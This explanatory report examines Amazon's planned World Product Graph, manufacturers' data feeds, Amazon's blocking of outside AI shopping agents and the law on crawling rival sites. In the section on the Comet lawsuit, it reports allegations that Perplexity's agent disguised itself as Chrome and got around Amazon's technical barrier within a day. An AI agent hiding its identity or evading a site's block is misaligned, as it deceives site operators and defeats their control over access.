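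Larger tests of general chatbots have produced much worse results. Cawley (2026), in *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time*, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude together got 86% of a study's shopping questions wrong. None of these is a retailer's assistant, so the result can't confirm or refute Amazon's 97%. The gap is so large that the two tests probably differ greatly in how hard the questions were or how strictly the researchers marked the answers. For example, strict researchers might mark an otherwise good recommendation wrong because the price was a day old.

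The result is still relevant because Perplexity can already search much of the web that Amazon proposes to crawl. If 86% is the average error rate for four chatbots that answered the same questions, Perplexity must have got at least 44% wrong, even if the other three got everything wrong. Access to other companies' pages was not enough on those questions. A product graph could do better than web search if Amazon sorts and checks the facts accurately in advance.

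Tom's Guide's *Shopping on Amazon or Walmart?* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, the two companies' shopping assistants hide American-made products. There are at least two possible explanations. Listings may not say where a product was made, in which case data from manufacturers could help. Or the assistants may have that information but rank other products higher, in which case more data would not help.

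An ordinary accuracy score could miss the products that the assistant leaves out. A shopper who asks for a frying pan might see five imported pans, all described correctly, and never learn about a sixth, made in Ohio, that they would have preferred.

### Would better data allow cheaper models?

TecStudio's *Amazon estuda catálogo de produtos de toda a internet para busca* (2026) reports that Amazon's staff also complained about the cost of answering customers' questions. They expected more product data to make the answers more accurate and let Amazon use cheaper AI models. None of the secondhand reports gives the current cost or the expected saving.

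The idea is plausible because the cost of an answer depends on which model is used and how much text it reads and writes. To work out which cartridge fits the P640, the assistant might have to read ten pages of 1,000 words each. If the link were already stored, it might need only a 50-word record, which is 1/200 as much text. A smaller model could probably do the job too, since it would only have to repeat a fact rather than weigh conflicting claims.

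Amazon's router already lets it use different models for different questions, so Amazon could make the change gradually. Suppose a hard question costs 20 times as much to answer as an easy one, and 30% of questions are hard. If stored facts turned half of the hard questions into easy ones, the average cost would fall by 43%. The remaining hard questions would account for most of the bill. Someone who asks why their P640 leaks ink after a cartridge change still needs a model that can reason about printers, however many "fits" links the database holds.

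Amazon's extraction system and DoorDash's matching system both use small models for routine work, which gives the idea some indirect support. But extraction and matching are narrow tasks with a fixed form, while customers can ask an assistant anything. A cheap model that confuses the 47 with the 47XL could lose the benefit of a good database. The evidence therefore supports using cheaper models for simple lookups much more than for every question.

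Building the database would use up some of the saving, because Amazon would have to collect and update facts about millions of products that nobody may ever ask about. The present assistant does most of its work only when someone asks a question. Using an AI agent to research an obscure accessory could cost more than answering the occasional question about it.

Amazon would also have to choose, to some extent, between higher accuracy and lower costs. If better data raised accuracy from 97% to 98% and a cheaper model brought it back down to 97%, Amazon would save money, but customers would get as many wrong answers as before.

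## What would Coca-Cola, Bayer and Procter and Gamble supply, and why?

The three companies would most likely supply the kind of data they already send to shops, such as product codes, ingredients, warnings, pack sizes and photographs. But nobody has reported which data Amazon wants from them, on what terms, or whether it would pay.

Coca-Cola and the German drug company Bayer have already signed up, according to the leaked document that The Jerusalem Post describes. Amazon held a summit about a trial with Procter & Gamble (P&G), the American maker of Gillette razors and Oral-B toothbrushes, but it is unclear whether the trial has begun. None of the three companies has commented.

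"Signed up" could mean several things. Amazon already receives product data from its suppliers, so Coca-Cola may have agreed only to let Amazon use that data more widely. Or it may have agreed to send a record of every drink it makes worldwide, which would be worth far more to Amazon.

### What the companies already send to shops

The core of a product record is the GTIN, or barcode number. A can of Coca-Cola has one GTIN, a pack of 12 cans has another, and a delivery case has a third. The supplier's record connects them, so a shop's software can calculate how many cans are in a case.

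The last digit of a GTIN is calculated from the others, so software can catch most typing errors. This check can't detect when a seller has put a genuine number on the wrong product. Amazon needs Coca-Cola's own record of what the number stands for to catch that.

GS1, the nonprofit that runs the barcode system, also sets standards for the rest of the record. GS1's *Global Data Model Attribute Implementation Guide* (2021) lists groups of facts such as contents and weight, nutrition, images, country of origin, legal compliance, and claims and certifications. The record for a Bayer medicine can also include its active ingredient, dose and label warnings.

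Many of these records travel through the Global Data Synchronization Network (GDSN). Coca-Cola loads a drink's record into a database connected to the network. Shops subscribe to the products they sell, and the network sends them the records and any later changes. This saves Coca-Cola from filling in a separate form for every shop. British suppliers can use one platform to reach Amazon and the supermarkets Tesco, Sainsbury's, Waitrose and Ocado, according to GS1 UK's *GDSN for Amazon*.

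The network began with shipping data and later added nutrients, ingredients, allergens and a limited number of claims, as Nielsen Brandbank's *How is Label Insight different from GDSN?* explains. Nielsen Brandbank was promoting a service that records everything printed on a package, so it had a reason to stress what the network leaves out. Some shops ask for more than the basic record. Grocery Outlet, an American supermarket chain, requests photographs of products in and out of their packaging, and documents such as organic certificates and safety data sheets.

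Coca-Cola and P&G have also worked to improve product data through a coalition set up by The Consumer Goods Forum (2020), a trade body for manufacturers and retailers. Walmart was a member too, but the published list did not include Bayer or Amazon.

### What would a continuous feed add?

Amazon began taking data from GDSN in late 2017. At first, brands used the connection to update data on products that already had an ASIN, Amazon's own product number, according to *What the Amazon GS1 Integration Means for Your Brand* (Gonzalez, 2018). The connection covered most, but not all, of the attributes Amazon wanted.

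A feed for the World Product Graph could also cover discontinued products and products that Amazon has never stocked. Coca-Cola, for example, stopped making the diet soda Tab in 2020. If Coca-Cola supplied an entry for Tab, an assistant could tell someone searching for it that it was discontinued and suggest the company's other diet sodas.

Continuous updates would matter most when a product changes. If Coca-Cola replaces a sweetener, shops may sell the old and new versions side by side for weeks. If a shopper avoids the new sweetener, an assistant with both ingredient lists and the date of the change could warn them to check the can. A crawler might not detect the change until its next visit.

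P&G could supply the "fits" links that Amazon's staff seem to want most. Oral-B's iO brush heads, for example, fit only iO toothbrushes. If P&G sent that fact directly, Amazon's software wouldn't have to infer it from sellers' descriptions.

Still, these are among the easiest partners Amazon could have chosen. They have staff who manage product data, and Amazon already sells much of what they make. Their data would probably improve the database's accuracy more than its coverage. Getting data from a coffee machine maker that doesn't supply Amazon with products would be a better test.

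### Questions about a bottle of aspirin

Suppose a shopper asks Alexa for Shopping about Bayer's low-dose aspirin. Bayer's data would settle some questions completely and be little help with others.

| Question | What Bayer's data could provide | What else the assistant would need |
|---|---|---|
| How much aspirin is in each tablet? | The answer, 81 milligrams | Nothing |
| Does it contain an ingredient I'm allergic to? | The answer, if the ingredient list is complete and current | Nothing |
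| Does the label warn people who take blood thinners? | The answer, from the text of the label | Nothing |
| Does Amazon's own aspirin contain the same dose? | Half of the comparison | The record for Amazon's product |
| Is the coated tablet gentler on the stomach? | Bayer's claim | Independent trials |
| Is the bottle hard to open with arthritis? | The type of cap | Reviews from people who have tried it |
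| Should I take one every day? | The directions and warnings | A doctor who knows the shopper's medical history |

Bayer is the best source for the first three answers because it makes the tablets and the law regulates what it prints on the label. The coating question is harder because Bayer may answer confidently whether or not independent trials support its answer.

A wrong answer to the last question is the most dangerous, because aspirin can cause serious bleeding. The right answer depends on the person as well as the product, so an assistant with perfect data on the tablets could still give bad medical advice.

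### Why would the brands take part?

One reason is to prevent mistakes about their products. Amazon Science's *Building product graphs automatically* reports that in 2020 Amazon's AutoKnow software identified product types with 87.7% accuracy, so it got about one in eight wrong. AutoKnow covered the kinds of goods that these three companies mostly sell. The software has surely improved since then, but Bayer already knows what its tablets are and could supply that information directly. Bayer also has a lot to lose if an assistant gives the wrong dose, since customers may blame the company.

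Brands also want AI assistants to recommend them, and an assistant can't recommend a drink as caffeine-free if it has no data on caffeine. A brand in eighth place on a page of search results may still get some sales, but if an assistant suggests only one or two products, the others are likely to get none. *Tips for brands to win with agentic commerce* (Ataman, 2026) quotes David Ingram of the software company Rezolve Ai, who calls AI-driven shopping a "transformation" in how people find products. The company sells tools for this kind of shopping, so it benefits if brands feel they must hurry.

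The extra work would be small. EcomCrew's *Amazon Shop Direct Now Accepts Third-Party Product Feeds* points out that the three feed companies working with Shop Direct also serve Google Shopping. A brand that already uses one of them could therefore send Amazon much the same file. Amazon vice president Amanda Doerr promotes these feeds as a "streamlined way to reach Amazon customers" in Digital Commerce 360's *Amazon opens up new AI-enabled Buy for Me, Shop Direct options* (2026). Amazon also says that large and small brands have asked to join Shop Direct, but it doesn't name them.

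But Coca-Cola sells mostly through shops, so it would benefit less from visitors to its own website than the merchants in Shop Direct do.

Refusing might not achieve much either, because Amazon could crawl a brand's website anyway. A feed gives the brand more say. PPC Land's *Amazon opens Shop Direct to third-party feeds* contrasts these voluntary feeds with Amazon's earlier listing of small merchants' goods without their consent.

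Amazon can also put pressure on its suppliers. In September 2020 it began requiring its wholesale suppliers in Britain to provide 60 extra pieces of data about their cartons, and it charged five pence a unit when they left out any of the five most important. A company that shipped 100,000 units without one of these would have owed £5,000. Paul Sweetman, an e-commerce manager at Ceuta Group, told GS1 UK that his company joined the data network "more out of necessity" than choice, to support its fastest-growing online account. Nobody has reported a similar charge for the World Product Graph, but a large supplier might find a request from Amazon hard to refuse.

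### Why might they hesitate?

The more shoppers rely on Amazon for facts about Bayer's products, the more Bayer depends on how Amazon presents them. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Program* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that Shop Direct aims to help customers who ask for a particular brand or product, "even if that product is only available in another store." That suits Bayer when someone asks for Bayer aspirin, but when someone just asks for aspirin, Amazon decides which brand to show first, and it has sold aspirin under its own Basic Care label.

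A good product graph could make this competition tougher. If it shows that two tablets contain the same drug at the same dose, many shoppers will pick the cheaper one. That is good for shoppers, but Bayer might not want to help build the graph.

Amazon's own-label business would learn little from most of the data beyond what is printed on the package, but product plans are more sensitive. If P&G sent Amazon the details of a new brush head three months before launch, or the date it would drop an old one, Amazon could prepare a rival product. P&G could avoid this by sending records only once a product is on sale, but then the database would not include upcoming changes.

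There is no published rule on whether Amazon's own-label staff could use World Product Graph data. Amazon has promised not to base stocking or pricing decisions on Buy for Me purchases, but that promise covers only those purchases.

The closest published terms are those for businesses that sell on Amazon's American marketplace. As of February 2025, they gave Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free license to use sellers' materials for any "Amazon product or service." The license lasts as long as the seller's rights in the materials, even if the seller leaves. Sellers can ask Amazon to stop particular uses, and Amazon promises to comply if sellers can't stop those uses themselves with its standard tools. But Amazon can change most of the terms with 15 days' notice, and sellers who don't accept a change have to leave.

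Amazon's terms on using materials for AI favor Amazon. The license that sellers grant it is broad enough to cover an AI assistant, while Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announced restrictions on using Amazon's own materials to develop AI.

Coca-Cola, Bayer and P&G may never have agreed to these terms for this project, and they are large enough to negotiate their own. A contract would give them more control over who uses their photographs, descriptions and information about unreleased products than over simple facts, such as how much sugar is in a can of Coca-Cola, which anyone can report.

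### When sellers supply the facts for advice

People often ask an assistant for advice because they don't want to rely on a seller's description. If the assistant gets its facts from the seller, they may hear the same description without realizing where it came from.

How much this matters depends on the question. Amazon's *Making search easier*, an article about its early product graph, gives "what yogurts are gluten-free?" and "longest-lasting watch battery" as examples of what shoppers might ask. Trusting the manufacturer over other sources is sensible for the yogurt, because the maker should know whether its product contains gluten, and a false answer could make someone ill and lead to a lawsuit. It would not settle which battery lasts longest, because each maker can choose a test that suits its own product, and several could claim to have the longest-lasting one.

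Brands can also skew the results without making any false claims. Suppose 20 yogurts are gluten-free, but only five, all from large brands, have that field filled in. An assistant that recommends only confirmed gluten-free yogurts would ignore the other 15. A brand might also promptly report a flattering fact about natural flavors but leave an optional caffeine field blank.

Brands also make honest mistakes in their product data. The Consumer Goods Forum's *End to End Value Chain Product Data Leapfrog Initiative* reports that in 2018 the forum's board called the accuracy and completeness of product data an urgent challenge for manufacturers and retailers. Amazon would therefore need to check brands' records against other sources even when a brand has no reason to mislead.

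Amazon could ask for proof of some claims, as Grocery Outlet does when it requests organic certificates. It could also store the source of every fact, so that the assistant could attribute a claim to the manufacturer and look for independent tests before comparing brands. Getting those tests would be harder than collecting manufacturers' feeds, because testers may want payment and have less reason than manufacturers to send Amazon their results.

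Amazon has its own interests, since it sells advertising to many of the same brands and competes with some of them. If the assistant recommends an Oral-B toothbrush, the shopper can't easily tell whether it was the best match or just had the most complete record. Amazon could find out by asking the assistant the same questions with and without the brands' data, then comparing both sets of recommendations with independent test results.

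## Why does Amazon block other companies' shopping agents?

Amazon says outside agents hide what they are, put customers' accounts at risk and shop badly. Perplexity, the AI search company that Amazon sued in November 2025 over its Comet browser, says the real reason is that software doesn't look at ads. There is good evidence that Comet's agent did not identify itself, but little that it harmed customers. Amazon has also told Perplexity and Meta to stay out of its store altogether, which goes well beyond asking their agents to identify themselves.

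### How a site turns agents away

A shop can start by asking crawlers to stay off certain pages. It does this in robots.txt, a file published on its website that lists crawlers by name and the pages each should not visit. The file isn't legally binding, and bots can ignore it, according to eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

Terms of use carry more legal weight because customers agree to them. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* quotes Amazon's terms as prohibiting "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools." But this contract is between Amazon and its customer, so if the owner of a Halden P610 printer sends an agent to buy ink, Amazon can probably enforce the terms more easily against the owner than against the company that made the agent.

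Amazon's terms also require agents to identify themselves by adding a snippet of text to their requests, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026). Browsers send a short text called a user-agent string with every page request, which normally gives the browser's name and version. Amazon can use an agent's snippet to recognize it and decide whether to send it the page.

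An agent that leaves out the snippet looks like an ordinary browser, so the shop has to look for other clues. The requests might come from a data center rather than a home, or the visitor might open 40 product pages in ten seconds. The shop can then refuse to load the page, show a warning or set a puzzle that is hard for software. These methods may miss a careful agent or turn away a person on an unusual network.

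An agent that identifies itself is therefore the easiest to block. Its maker has little reason to follow the identification rule unless Amazon admits at least some agents that do.

### The suit over Comet

Comet is a web browser, like Chrome, with an optional agent called the Assistant. If the printer owner asks for black ink, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon pages in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The purchase goes through the owner's Amazon account.

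Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop deploying shopping agents in November 2024, before Comet launched. On August 19, 2025, it put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the barrier. Amazon also alleges that Comet presented itself as Chrome, and that a Perplexity executive denied it was "agentic" although the company advertised it that way. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the user-agent string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

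Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco on November 4. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Perplexity's Comet was shopping for a real person. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick." Perplexity had already accused Amazon of "bullying" over an earlier legal threat.

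On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, though she indicated that the decision was close. She found that Comet probably entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that once a website prohibits agents, an agent that keeps using customers' accounts may break the law even if those customers approve.

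The order would have barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts and made the company destroy the Amazon data it had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put it on hold that month, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

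### The appeals court's ruling

The appeal depended on the meaning of "accesses." The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon said it had spent much more than that, including many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block Comet.

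Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, arguing that Apple doesn't visit a shop when Safari fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do on a page, whereas Perplexity's servers make those decisions for Comet. Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, which showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. The same appeals court held Power liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed.

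On August 4, 2026, the court sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The customer's browser loads the page, and Perplexity sees only what the browser passes on, so the customer "accesses" Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. The judges in the Power case had assumed, without discussing the point, that Power accessed Facebook. Smith also noted that the Act is mainly a criminal law, so Amazon's reading might make customers who used Comet criminals.

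WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the anti-hacking law. The ruling is narrow because the judges stopped at the question of access and did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. They left other kinds of claim open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The court sent the case back to Chesney, although Deutscher's article incorrectly says the court dismissed it.

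Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The disputed statement probably concerns how the Assistant works, since the ruling depended on that. Smith wrote that the court had not considered what would happen if new facts showed Perplexity controlling the Assistant more closely, so such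 evidence could revive the hacking claim. Nobody has reported a ruling on the amended complaint. As of early December, Perplexity is still defending the suit, but no court order keeps Comet off Amazon.

### The block on Muse

Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026. Unlike Comet, which runs on the customer's computer, Muse has its own computer and browser in the cloud. It pays with a card number generated for each purchase and asks the user before spending money, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*.

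Comet opens Amazon pages from the customer's computer, while Muse opens them from a machine in Meta's cloud. The reasoning that protected Perplexity in court may therefore not protect Meta, although reports of Amazon's dispute with Meta mention no lawsuit.

Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday, September 20. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use that Amazon's customers had accepted.

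Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, said that outside apps that shop for customers should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision on whether to take part. She compared them with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal with restaurants and airlines. Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping data from customers' accounts.

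Meta had addressed the login question when it launched Muse. It said the agent can use people's passwords and payment methods but "has no visibility into" them because Muse keeps them in secure storage. Meta did not answer three news outlets' questions about the block. Herrera reported that Zuckerberg, discussing companies that had not joined Muse, said in October that not everyone wants to be an early adopter and that Meta would work with those companies on terms that made sense for them.

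### Does Amazon also block Google, OpenAI and Grok?

Amazon has told some of Google's and OpenAI's crawlers not to visit its site, a weaker measure than the one it took against Muse. In August 2025 it added six AI crawlers to its robots.txt file, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and the French AI company Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted the change, thought it was too late to stop AI companies from training on Amazon's data, because they already had it.

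Amazon had also blocked GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI. In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported, it added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when someone asks a question, and OAI-SearchBot, which supplies OpenAI's search engine. If these programs follow the file, ChatGPT can't check today's price for the 47XL cartridge on Amazon's page. The effect could be large, since OpenAI's researchers estimated that the programs helped with about 50 million shopping questions a day.

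| Company or product | What Amazon has done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | Technical barrier in August 2025, then a lawsuit | Court papers |
| Meta's Muse | Block with a popup since September 20, 2026 | Amazon's statements and the popup |
| OpenAI | Asked three of its programs to stay away | Amazon's robots.txt file |
| Google | Asked at least one AI crawler to stay away | Amazon's robots.txt file |
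| Grok | Unclear | No confirmation |

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds in its headline that Amazon "plans to block Google and OpenAI's too." The article says Amazon is working to block them, but it quotes nobody at Amazon on this and may only be describing the robots.txt changes. RetailWire goes further and says Amazon has blocked dozens of agents, including ChatGPT, so the policy didn't start with Muse.

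Reports that Amazon blocks Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, remain unconfirmed, and TechSpot doesn't mention Grok. If Grok tried to shop on Amazon for a customer, the identification rule would presumably apply to it too.

### Do Amazon's reasons hold up?

Amazon's best-supported complaint is that some shopping agents don't identify themselves. Smith calls Perplexity's decision not to use an identifying user-agent string the core of the dispute. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself either, and Meta has not publicly denied this.

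Amazon argues that traffic from agents forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. If Halden pays for its ink ad by the number of views, it shouldn't have to pay for views by software. If agents labelled every request, Amazon could easily remove those views, and the labels might also help it investigate an order that a customer says they never placed. These are reasons to label agents, but not to block agents that carry the label.

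Amazon has produced less evidence on security. It told the court that several researchers had confirmed risks in Comet. Perplexity replied that it had dealt with any such risks and that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one example in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Smith accepted that the declaration gave the concern "some support" but called Amazon's argument weak. The court was considering whether to restore a temporary order, so Amazon may bring better evidence later.

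Amazon and Meta may both be telling the truth about how Muse handles passwords. If Meta keeps a password where the AI model can't read it, Amazon is right that Meta's system stores it and Meta is right that the agent can't see it. Deutscher reports that a second AI agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions such as purchases, but that Meta could in theory still look at data in people's Muse machines. Meta is testing a version that would prevent this and plans to release it in late 2026.

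The privacy concern has some basis too. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity, and these can show more than the task needs, such as the customer's home address or last month's orders. Chesney found strong evidence that private account information reached Perplexity's servers this way. Amazon says Muse can open a customer's account pages and purchase history when the customer asks, and it regards this as an undisclosed outsider "moving through customer accounts." However, the customer chose to use the agent and asked it to look. A clear notice of what the agent sends to its maker would help customers who don't realize how much it can see.

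Amazon has the least evidence for its claim that the Assistant shops badly. It said in its declarations that the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations." Smith found this harm abstract, and thought it was also unclear how much customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The declarations described what might happen, and he cited no count of bad orders. Amazon could make a stronger case by comparing a few thousand Comet orders with the best offers available at the time. Without that comparison, its argument depends on statements like Jassy's complaint that outside agents get prices and delivery estimates wrong.

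Amazon also told Business Insider that agents bypass its personalized pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. This seems to conflict with its complaint that Muse can read purchase histories, since an agent can't use a history it isn't allowed to see. Amazon could resolve this by sharing selected records with agents it approves.

### A customer's choice, or Amazon's?

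Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the person using it, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. By that reasoning, if the printer owner may buy ink on Amazon, they may ask another person or an agent to buy it for them. The argument is strong for a single purchase, since few people would object if the owner's daughter logged in and ordered the cartridge.

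The argument is weaker for a company that does this for millions of people. The daughter sees one account, while a flaw in Muse could expose every account it uses. Amazon also has to deal with customers when something goes wrong. A customer's consent is a good answer to the charge that an agent is snooping, but it doesn't mean Amazon has to accept any software the customer picks.

Amazon's comparison with delivery apps doesn't fit Comet well. A delivery app usually has its own accounts with customers and can present a restaurant's menu and prices as it likes. Comet works inside the customer's Amazon account, where Amazon still sets the price, takes the payment and ships the goods, so it is more like a personal shopper who uses the customer's login. Muse is somewhat closer to a delivery app because it supplies its own payment card.

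Several civil liberties groups worried that Amazon's legal argument would have effects beyond shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute says in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* that it joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Smith's opinion partly reflects such concerns. He wrote that restoring the order would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

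Perplexity also argues that Amazon is protecting its income. In a passage quoted by RetailWire, it said that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" and that nobody can persuade them to buy extras. FindLaw reports that Amazon rejected this explanation and pointed to the risk of a worse shopping experience. Amazon does have a commercial reason to keep other agents out, since it has a large advertising business to protect and its own agent to promote. But that doesn't prove this is why it blocks them, and a company with no ads might also object to unidentified software in its customers' accounts.

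Amazon's demands suggest that it had concerns beyond hidden identity and weak security. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, so it can't have been reacting to mistakes that Comet had made. It also asked Meta to take Amazon out of Muse, and in its reported statements it has not offered to let Muse back in if Meta adds a label or stores passwords differently. Amazon would have had good reason to make such an offer if identity and security were the only problems.

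Amazon may simply regard removal as the safe choice until the two companies agree on terms. Some of its concerns could also be sincere, even if advertising matters more. The evidence is consistent with Amazon having several real objections to these agents and wanting control over them even if their makers resolved every objection. Critics also say that Amazon's own agent shops on other companies' sites, some of which never invited it.

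### On what terms would Amazon let agents in?

Hendrickson said that agents must operate openly and that their makers must accept a shop's decision not to take part. The second condition lets Amazon block even an agent that operates openly.

In its reported statements, Amazon has not explained how an agent could earn approval. Jassy's requirement of a "right exchange of value" suggests Amazon would want something in return for access, but he has not said what. It could be a commission on sales, ads inside the agent's answers, or information about what people asked the agent before buying.

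No known partnership opens Amazon's store to an outside shopping agent. Meta and Amazon do business together in other areas, but Amazon still blocks Muse. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* argues that a partnership between Amazon and OpenAI could put both companies ahead in AI shopping. This is a research firm's forecast and doesn't establish that Amazon allows ChatGPT to place orders.

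An agreement would not be technically difficult. Muse could, for example, use the shared rules of Google's Universal Commerce Protocol to identify itself and get the current price and delivery date for the 47XL directly from Amazon's system. If Amazon also let customers approve the agent from their own accounts, Meta wouldn't need to store their Amazon passwords.

That would deal with most of Amazon's stated objections, but Muse's users still wouldn't see the ads on Amazon's pages. Perplexity's charge would look much weaker if Amazon offered such a connection to any agent that met a published security standard, and largely right if Amazon admitted only agents whose makers paid or agreed to show its ads.

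## May Amazon crawl rival sites while closing its own?

American law probably lets Amazon read other shops' public pages and copy facts such as prices and sizes. Amazon takes a bigger legal risk if it copies photographs and reviews, breaks terms it has accepted, or bypasses software that blocks crawlers. European law gives shops more protection. Crawling other companies' sites doesn't oblige Amazon to let their agents into its own store, so the charge of a double standard is mainly about fairness.

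Reuters could not find out how Amazon would crawl other retailers' websites, or whether it would always need permission, according to The Jerusalem Post. The method matters because Amazon may be free to copy a price from an open page but not from one that requires a login.

### Amazon's rules for its crawlers

Amazon publishes rules for three programs that visit websites. Amazonbot collects information to improve Amazon's products and services, and Amazon may use it to train AI models. Amzn-SearchBot gathers pages for search features such as Alexa's. Amzn-User fetches live pages, for example when a customer asks Alexa something that requires current information.

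Amazon says these programs follow robots.txt, so a shop can block Amazonbot there. But if the file doesn't mention Amzn-SearchBot and allows other search crawlers, Amazon follows the instructions meant for those crawlers. Most shops want to appear on Google, so a shop that has never heard of Amzn-SearchBot usually allows it. Amzn-User "may not follow all robots.txt directives," because a customer may have started the request.

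The World Product Graph would fit Amazonbot's stated purpose, which includes giving customers more accurate information. But the rules cover only the three named programs. If Amazon used a different crawler, a shop could block all three and still end up in the database.

Shops can at least recognize the named crawlers. Amazon publishes the text each one sends with its requests and the internet addresses it uses, so a shop can spot an impostor. The crawlers ignore "crawl-delay," a line in robots.txt that asks for a pause between requests, so a shop can use the file to tell Amazonbot which pages to avoid but can't use it to slow the crawler down.

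### Is it hacking to crawl a public page?

The leading American case concerns hiQ Labs, which copied job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles. It used them to predict which employees were likely to leave and sold the predictions to employers. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and said it had put up technical barriers.

Judge Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.*, divided computers into those open to everyone, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. On her reading, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, applies only where a site generally requires permission. Public LinkedIn profiles were open to everyone, and so are most shops' product pages. By this reasoning, Amazon wouldn't violate the Act if it kept reading an office supplies chain's public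 pages after the chain told it to stay away.

Liability under the anti-hacking law depends on how Amazon reached a page, not on whether it took a price, a specification table, a photo or a review. For example, the hiQ ruling would not protect Amazon if its software got past a working password system to find the wholesale prices of Sammy Gorin, the New York artist whose products turned up in Buy for Me. The ruling might protect Amazon if her pages were accidentally open to everyone.

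Berzon's ruling has limits too. She was reviewing a temporary order, so she only had to decide whether hiQ had raised "serious questions" about the law. Her court also covers only the western states.

Shops can also sue for trespass if a crawler damages their computers or stops them working properly, as Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. In 2000, eBay won a temporary order on this ground against Bidder's Edge, which collected auction listings from many sites. Amazon could largely avoid this problem by crawling slowly.

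### Can a shop forbid crawling in its terms of use?

Although hiQ won that appeal, LinkedIn eventually won its claim for breach of contract. LinkedIn's user agreement banned automated copying, and hiQ had accepted it.

Amazon may not have accepted the chain's terms. Courts usually enforce terms that a visitor agreed to by ticking a box, but are reluctant to enforce terms that a site merely links to at the foot of a page. A crawler can read the page for an ink cartridge without ticking a box. The chain would have to show that Amazon knew or should have known about the terms and accepted them by continuing to crawl. Sending Amazon's lawyers a copy would prove that Amazon knew about the terms, but not necessarily that it accepted them.

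If the terms bind Amazon, they could cover all four kinds of data, including facts that copyright doesn't protect. But courts disagree about whether federal copyright law overrides such terms. In 2024 Judge William Alsup held that it did in the social network X's suit against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling*. Bright Data also defeated a claim that it had broken Meta's terms. Zyte sells scraping tools and would benefit from a broad reading of the Meta ruling, but its *Balancing innovation and regulation in data scraping* cautions that the ruling depended on the facts of the case.

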